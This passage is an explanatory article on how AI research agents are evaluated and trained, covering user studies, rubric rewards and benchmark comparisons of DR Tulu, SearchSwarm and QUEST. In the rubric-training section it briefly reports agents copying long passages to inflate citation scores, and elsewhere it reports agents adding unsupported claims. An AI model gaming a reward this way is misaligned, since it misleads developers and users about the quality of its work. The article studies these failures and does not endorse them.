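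Balepur and colleagues tested whether better-designed judges could have caught these problems. They gave four models the same context the users had, a definition of each problem and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the user would be satisfied. No model did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer.

I think this result is a little less damning than it sounds. The team matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, so always guessing "liked" is right two-thirds of the time. A judge that caught half of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged a quarter of the liked ones would be equally accurate but far more useful to a developer. The claim that the first test could not detect any of the problems also seems too strong, since that test measured, among other things, whether reports carried out the requested changes.

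The interviews also have limits, since they covered only one agent and one profession, and people rated the reports without checking every fact. Some users trusted the interface too much. It highlighted the text that met each request, and when nothing was highlighted, they assumed the information didn't exist, when in fact the agent had made a mistake.

Still, the team could have learned some things only by asking real users. In a survey before the interviews, users said they disliked the clarifying questions that other research agents ask, because they had to explain themselves again. They found it easier to choose from a list of suggestions. A test with simulated users wouldn't show this, because simulated users don't get tired of repeating themselves. Yet of 31 papers on personalization at a leading language-processing conference in 2025, Balepur and colleagues found only two that included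 studies with real end users.

### The same question about search engines

Researchers have worried about this since long before search agents. The standard way to test a search engine is to run a fixed set of queries and score the lists it returns, with no user involved. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues checked whether search engines that scored better on such a test helped people find more.

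They compared a basic ranking method with a newer one called Okapi. On older queries, Okapi had improved average precision by 81%. This measure is high when relevant documents come near the top of the list. Twelve librarians and 12 graduate students then used both systems to answer six questions, with 20 minutes for each. One was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar. On average, participants found 33% of the correct items with the basic system and 39% with Okapi, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and all of it came from the sugar question. On a question about falling birth rates, Okapi's test score was more than four times as high as the basic system's, yet participants did no better with it.

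Hersh and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of evaluation don't give the same results. But when they ran the standard test on the six new questions, Okapi's advantage was only 17.6%, almost the same as the 18.2% improvement in what people found. A study with 24 people and six questions could easily miss a real effect of that size. Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, ran another study with 24 people and six factual questions. The better engine's average precision was 0.35, against 0.27 for the other, but again people did not answer significantly more questions with it.

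*The Good and the Bad System*, a larger study from 2008, did find a link. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues had 56 people search on 56 topics. For each topic, the researchers picked the engines with the highest and lowest scores out of three. People saved an average of 3.4 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.2 with the worse one, and they found their first relevant document sooner with the better engine. But on the topics where the better engine's score was only about 30% higher, the number of documents people saved did not differ significantly. Turpin and Hersh had compared engines with a gap of about that size, which may be why they found no link.

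People seem to make up for a slightly worse search engine by searching more. In the 2008 study, they issued 4.1 queries per topic with the worse engine and 3.3 with the better one. Someone reading an agent's report has less opportunity to do this, because the agent has already chosen what to search for and what to leave out. So small differences between agents might matter more to users than small differences between search engines did, though these studies can't settle that.

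They also show that satisfaction is a poor measure of success. On the 14 topics with the largest gap between engines, people saved 3.2 relevant documents with the worse engine and 5.0 with the better one, but weren't significantly more satisfied with it. In the study by Hersh and colleagues, people who knew more about a topic found fewer of the correct items, perhaps because they stopped looking too early.

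### Which method to use for which question

A freelancer in DRACO asked how to divide savings between retirement and education accounts. With a rubric, a grader can check whether a report has the right contribution limits and warns about penalties for early withdrawal. The grader can score a hundred agents by the same standard, which also makes the rubric convenient as a reward in training. But whoever writes the rubric has to guess what the freelancer cares about.

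The freelancer knows their own situation, so when voting they would notice if a report assumed a steady salary or ignored their worry about a bad winter, and might well prefer a less complete report that avoided both mistakes. They probably wouldn't notice an out-of-date contribution limit. Thousands of votes wouldn't correct that error if most voters were equally unaware of it.

In an interview, the freelancer can explain why they prefer one report, but that explanation is still an opinion about a report they have just read. To learn whether the report helped, a researcher would have to give people a decision to make and check the result, much as Hersh and colleagues counted the countries that people found. For savings, the researcher could ask people to draw up a plan with each agent's help, then have an accountant review the plans without knowing which agent helped with each one.

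Rubrics can take far more of people's time than user interviews. Interviewing 21 people about MyScholarQA took about 32 hours of their time, while 2,800 hours went into ResearchRubrics. In that time, a developer could interview 21 people about each of nearly 90 versions of an agent, not counting the work of arranging and analysing the interviews. But anyone can reuse the rubrics on a new agent without finding more people to interview.

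## Whether skill at short answers carries over to reports

Developers use short-answer questions both to train search agents and to test them. In small open models, learning to find single facts only partly carries over to writing reports, so a high BrowseComp score is limited evidence that such a model will write good reports. How much carries over seems to depend on what the model has to write at the end of each search, as well as on the kind of question.

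### Why short answers suit training

Training a search agent usually has two stages. In supervised training, the model imitates complete searches by another model, often a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, it tries each question several times, gets a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what its better attempts did. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

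> advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose an agent tries the lighthouse puzzle eight times and gives the right answer, Smeaton's Tower, in two of them. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, which nobody has to read the answers to assign, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two right attempts each get an advantage of about 1.7, and the six wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

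*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) points out that reports have no reference answer. A crude score can easily give every attempt the same reward, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, describe two scoring methods that failed for roughly this reason. When a judge marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, about half of the scores were close to 1. When the judge decided whether each report beat one by a stronger model, the agent in training lost almost every time. The researchers ended up scoring each report relative to a reference report, much as DeepResearch Bench does.

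Most of the open data for training search agents therefore consists of short-answer questions. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific work, argues that such questions give agents limited practice in exploring a subject broadly and combining the evidence.

### Scores on four report benchmarks

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, argue that reinforcement learning on short answers "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks". Their agent, DR Tulu, starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and practises on reports directly. They compared it with other open agents on DeepResearch Bench and three more tests of long answers, which cover scientific literature (SQAv2), health (HealthBench) and academic questions (ResearchQA):

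| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

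The first four agents learned mainly from short-answer questions. (HealthBench scores can be negative because the test deducts points for harmful advice.)

These averages don't show that short-answer training caused the low scores. Search-R1 and ASearcher started from older models than DR Tulu did. Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting point, averages 36.5 with simple retrieval and no training as a search agent, which is more than twice Search-R1's average. Without the scores of the older starting models, we can't tell whether short-answer training made them worse at reports, had no effect, or helped a little.

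SQAv2 also exaggerates DR Tulu's lead. Part of its score is for citations, and none of the other open agents produce any, so they get zero for that part. On the other three benchmarks, Tongyi averages 51.2 and DR Tulu 58.0, which reduces the gap from 15.6 points to 6.8. A reader would certainly miss the citations, but an agent can leave them out and still be good at research. (Search-R1 averages only 12.4 on those three benchmarks, so citations don't explain its low scores.)

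Tongyi is the clearest evidence against the simple view that short-answer training ruins reports. Like Search-R1, it was trained mainly on short answers, yet its average is more than three times as high. Tongyi's much larger size might explain the difference, but WebExplorer is the same size as DR Tulu and still averages 44.4.

### Removing one kind of training data

An experiment within the DR Tulu project is better evidence, because it varies the training data but keeps the starting model the same. For the supervised stage, Shao and colleagues had GPT-5 carry out about 16,000 searches for the model to imitate. Some answered short factual questions, including ones from HotpotQA, and others gave long answers to real requests from Search Arena and from users of OpenScholar, a scientific question-answering tool. The team then trained one version on only the long answers and another on only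 the short ones.

Scores fell substantially on every report benchmark when the long answers were removed from the training mixture. Removing the short answers instead hardly changed report scores, but the model did noticeably worse on short-answer tests such as 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. Having fewer examples is unlikely to explain the drop on reports, because training on 5% of the full mixture was enough to raise report scores a lot, and using more than half added little.

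Shao and colleagues conclude that short-form training alone "does not reliably transfer" to open-ended research. The experiment supports this, at least for an eight-billion-parameter model trained by imitation. But the version trained on short answers saw only questions with one right answer and had little practice in writing more than that answer. Either could have hurt its reports.

Some developers now train on both kinds of task. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains on searches by DeepSeek-V3.2 for deep search and searches by GPT-5 for deep research, because GPT-5 writes better long answers.

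### Short questions with long explanations

In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent only on short-answer questions, and it still wrote much better reports. They started from Tongyi DeepResearch and taught it to divide a task among copies of itself. Each copy investigates one part and sends back a short report with links. The main agent then gives its answer with a full explanation and citations, even when the question asks for a single name.

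The training examples were complete searches in this format, and the team kept only those that ended in the right answer. For the lighthouse puzzle, the agent would have had to answer "Smeaton's Tower" and explain, with sources, how the tower fits each clue. An automatic check of a short answer can therefore select examples in which a model gathers and presents a lot of evidence.

SearchSwarm averages 64.2 on the four report benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for Tongyi and 65.6 for DR Tulu:

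| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | SearchSwarm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQAv2 | 46.5 | 79.2 | 32.7 |
| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 80.2 | 13.5 |
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 52.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.6 | 44.4 | 3.8 |

More than half of the total gain comes from SQAv2, where Tongyi lost points for having no citations. The average gain on the other three benchmarks is about eight points. Lan and colleagues used only 200 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA, so those two comparisons are less precise.

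SearchSwarm credits both the cited explanations and the practice in dividing up a task. No experiment tests the two separately, and the model was also trained to imitate other models' searches, so it may have learned to write better from them. Still, the result rules out the strong claim that an agent can't learn to write good reports from questions with one right answer.

A comparison in *QUEST* also suggests that the final answer matters. Xie and colleagues trained QUEST-30B from the same base model as Tongyi, using Tongyi's searches in the training examples. They had GPT-5.2 polish the reports in those examples, and also used reinforcement learning on a mix of checkable and open-ended tasks. QUEST-30B scored 6.4 points lower than Tongyi on BrowseComp but 4.8 points higher on DeepResearch Bench. The better reports can't be due to a better base model, although several parts of the training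 could have contributed.

### Rewarding reports directly

DR Tulu's reinforcement learning uses only requests for long answers and bases the reward on "evolving rubrics". Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each request and writes initial criteria. During training, the agent writes several reports on the same request. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds criteria for good material that the rubric misses, and for bad habits such as copying long passages to get a better citation score. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then grades each report by the weighted share of criteria it meets, much as in DRACO. The method drops any criterion on which all the reports get the same score, since it can't distinguish better reports from worse ones, and keeps those that separate the reports most. As the agent improves, new criteria replace those that have become too easy.

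This stage raised DR Tulu's average on the report benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Rubrics that changed during training beat fixed ones by up to two points, so most of the gain didn't depend on changing them. In a shorter test with fixed rubrics, criteria written after a web search raised the average by 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for criteria written from the model's memory.

Training an agent with rewards for reports takes a lot of compute. DR Tulu's final training run took 27,000 hours of GPU time. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, got comparable results on three report benchmarks with 750 hours of reinforcement learning. They collect evidence on a topic, divide it into sub-questions, and then write both the request and its rubric from that evidence, so the agent loses no points for leaving out something the request didn't mention. This is close to answer-first construction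 and has a similar weakness, because a request written to fit the collected evidence may not be one that a person would make.

### From reports back to short answers

Practice on reports also improved short answers. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on three short-answer benchmarks before and after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on long answers. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, did the same with another agent based on Qwen3-8B, over 1,400 steps. In RubricEM, a judge scores the planning, research and review stages as well as the final report. The scores are percentages:

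| Benchmark | DR Tulu, before | DR Tulu, after | RubricEM, before | RubricEM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| 2Wiki | 66.5 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 | 39.0 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | – | – | 37.0 | 53.0 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 |

(The two agents used different search tools, so the comparison that matters is before and after, not one agent against the other.)

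Scores for simple lookups hardly moved. RubricEM's SimpleQA score had little room to rise, but DR Tulu's had room and gained only 0.4 points. Most of the gain in DR Tulu's average came from WebWalkerQA, where an agent has to follow links through a website, and about 70% of RubricEM's came from DeepSearchQA, which often asks for a complete list. Reports require an agent to keep searching after it has found one useful page, which would also help on both of these tests.

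Both agents had already seen short-answer examples during supervised training. The results therefore show that training on reports can strengthen a model's existing skill at short answers, but not that reports alone would teach it. Most of the short-answer tests were also much easier than BrowseComp.

DR Tulu does very badly on harder tasks with checkable answers. When Xie and colleagues ran it on the everyday tasks of Mind2Web 2, it completed only 1.6% of them, while Tongyi completed 16.7%. Shao and colleagues normally limit DR Tulu to ten tool calls per question, which may be too few for such tasks. In QUEST, reinforcement learning substantially improved the reports but slightly lowered the scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge.

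### Training on more than single entities

The successor to DR Tulu is meant to make varied tasks cheap enough for large-scale training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also runs Asta, published *Introducing DR Tulu 2* on 1 December 2026. The technical report *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, notes that existing methods for generating tasks to use with a local document collection mostly produce questions about a single entity, like the lighthouse puzzle. An agent can get good at such questions without learning to follow a company through its financial filings or compare the findings of several papers.

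The DR-Anything method starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 "seeds", such as user queries or the names of things to ask about. A research agent explores the collection from each seed and uses what it finds to write a question and a way to check the answer. The system then predicts what an agent in training would search for and downloads the relevant pages once, so the agent can practise without the live web. This cut the cost of searching about 260-fold and the average wait per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

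Chen and colleagues used the method to build tasks for general web search, finance and scientific literature. They trained DR-Tulu2-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on all three in turn, using only reinforcement learning. It averages 49.3% over ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent. On BrowseComp it scores 44.6%, slightly above the larger Tongyi's 43.4%. Adding the science and finance tasks raised the average further and improved scores on some benchmarks outside those two fields.

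This is good evidence that varied practice helps, but it doesn't show that the tasks match what people ask. A question written from a set of documents can be answered from them, but there may be no documents that answer a real query such as "GLP-1 and diabetes".

### Whether rankings agree

Training experiments show what a model can learn. A buyer is more likely to ask whether the agent with the best short-answer score also writes the best reports. *QUEST* gives scores for several agents on both kinds of task:

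| Agent | BrowseComp | DeepResearch Bench | LiveResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.8 | 50.6 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2 | 49.6 | – |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5 | 47.0 | – |
| QUEST-35B | 45.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 40.5 | 56.3 |
| QUEST-30B | 37.0 | 45.3 | 74.1 |
| OpenResearcher | 26.3 | 35.4 | 61.3 |

These seven agents rank in nearly the same order on BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation is the same if we use QUEST-35B's BrowseComp score of 64.6, which it reaches when it can clear its working memory and start again. The agents differ greatly in overall strength, which makes similar rankings more likely. For example, OpenResearcher would be unlikely to beat Claude Opus 4.5 at either task.

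Among the four open agents, which are closer in size, BrowseComp is a much worse predictor of rank on LiveResearchBench, with a rank correlation of zero. Tongyi falls from second to last, and QUEST-30B rises from third to first. With only four agents, one or two unusual results could produce this. The two report benchmarks also rank the QUEST models differently, so the difference between short answers and reports doesn't explain all of the changes in rank.

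Model size affects the two skills differently as well. Xie and colleagues applied their supervised training to models with as few as two billion parameters. The smallest was competitive with much larger systems on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, but fell far behind them on both report benchmarks. Someone choosing a small model to run on a private computer could easily be misled by its short-answer scores about how well it writes reports.

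### Whether agents fail in the same way

If short answers and reports required the same skills, agents might fail in similar ways on both. Yu and colleagues examined the steps that agents took on four deep-search benchmarks and on DeepResearch Bench. On xbench-DeepSearch, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks, while MiroThinker-30B, an open model in the same search system, did so in one. On BrowseComp, poor search queries were the main problem for both models.

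The systems that wrote reports had other problems. One using GPT-5 strayed from the original request in 51 of 100 tasks, often because it stopped following the user's constraints or the required format. Another, using Step-3.5-Flash, did this in only seven tasks, but in 80 it added claims that its sources didn't support.

Because Yu and colleagues gave their judge different lists of errors for the two kinds of task, their results don't establish that deep search fails at searching and deep research fails at writing. "Stopped too early" was on the list for deep search but not for reports, so the judge couldn't use that label for a report agent that stopped too early. They also tested different agents on each kind of task, so the study can't show whether the same agent fails differently on the two or whether rankings agree.

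One agent may gain much more than another from the same training. GPT-5-mini mostly needs to learn to keep going, which would probably help with reports too. But learning to write better search queries wouldn't stop an agent from forgetting, halfway through a long report, that the user wanted only two pages.

### Frontier models

Most of the training evidence comes from open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Developers who want models like these to write good reports should include reports in the training, or at least require cited explanations for short answers. Buyers should check report scores separately from short-answer scores.

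Much less is known about frontier models. The three proprietary agents in the table rank in the same order on BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, but all three date from 2025. Shao and colleagues also found that GPT-5 with ordinary search averaged 65.8 on their four report benchmarks, about the same as the 64.9 for OpenAI's dedicated Deep Research system. A strong general model may therefore need less special training to write a good report than an eight-billion-parameter model.

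Newer frontier models have also improved at both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored about 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp and 13 points higher on DRACO. Skill carrying over from short answers to reports would explain this, but so would Anthropic having trained the newer model on both. Only the companies know what data they trained their models on, and only they could test whether the skill carries over by retraining a model without the short-answer data.
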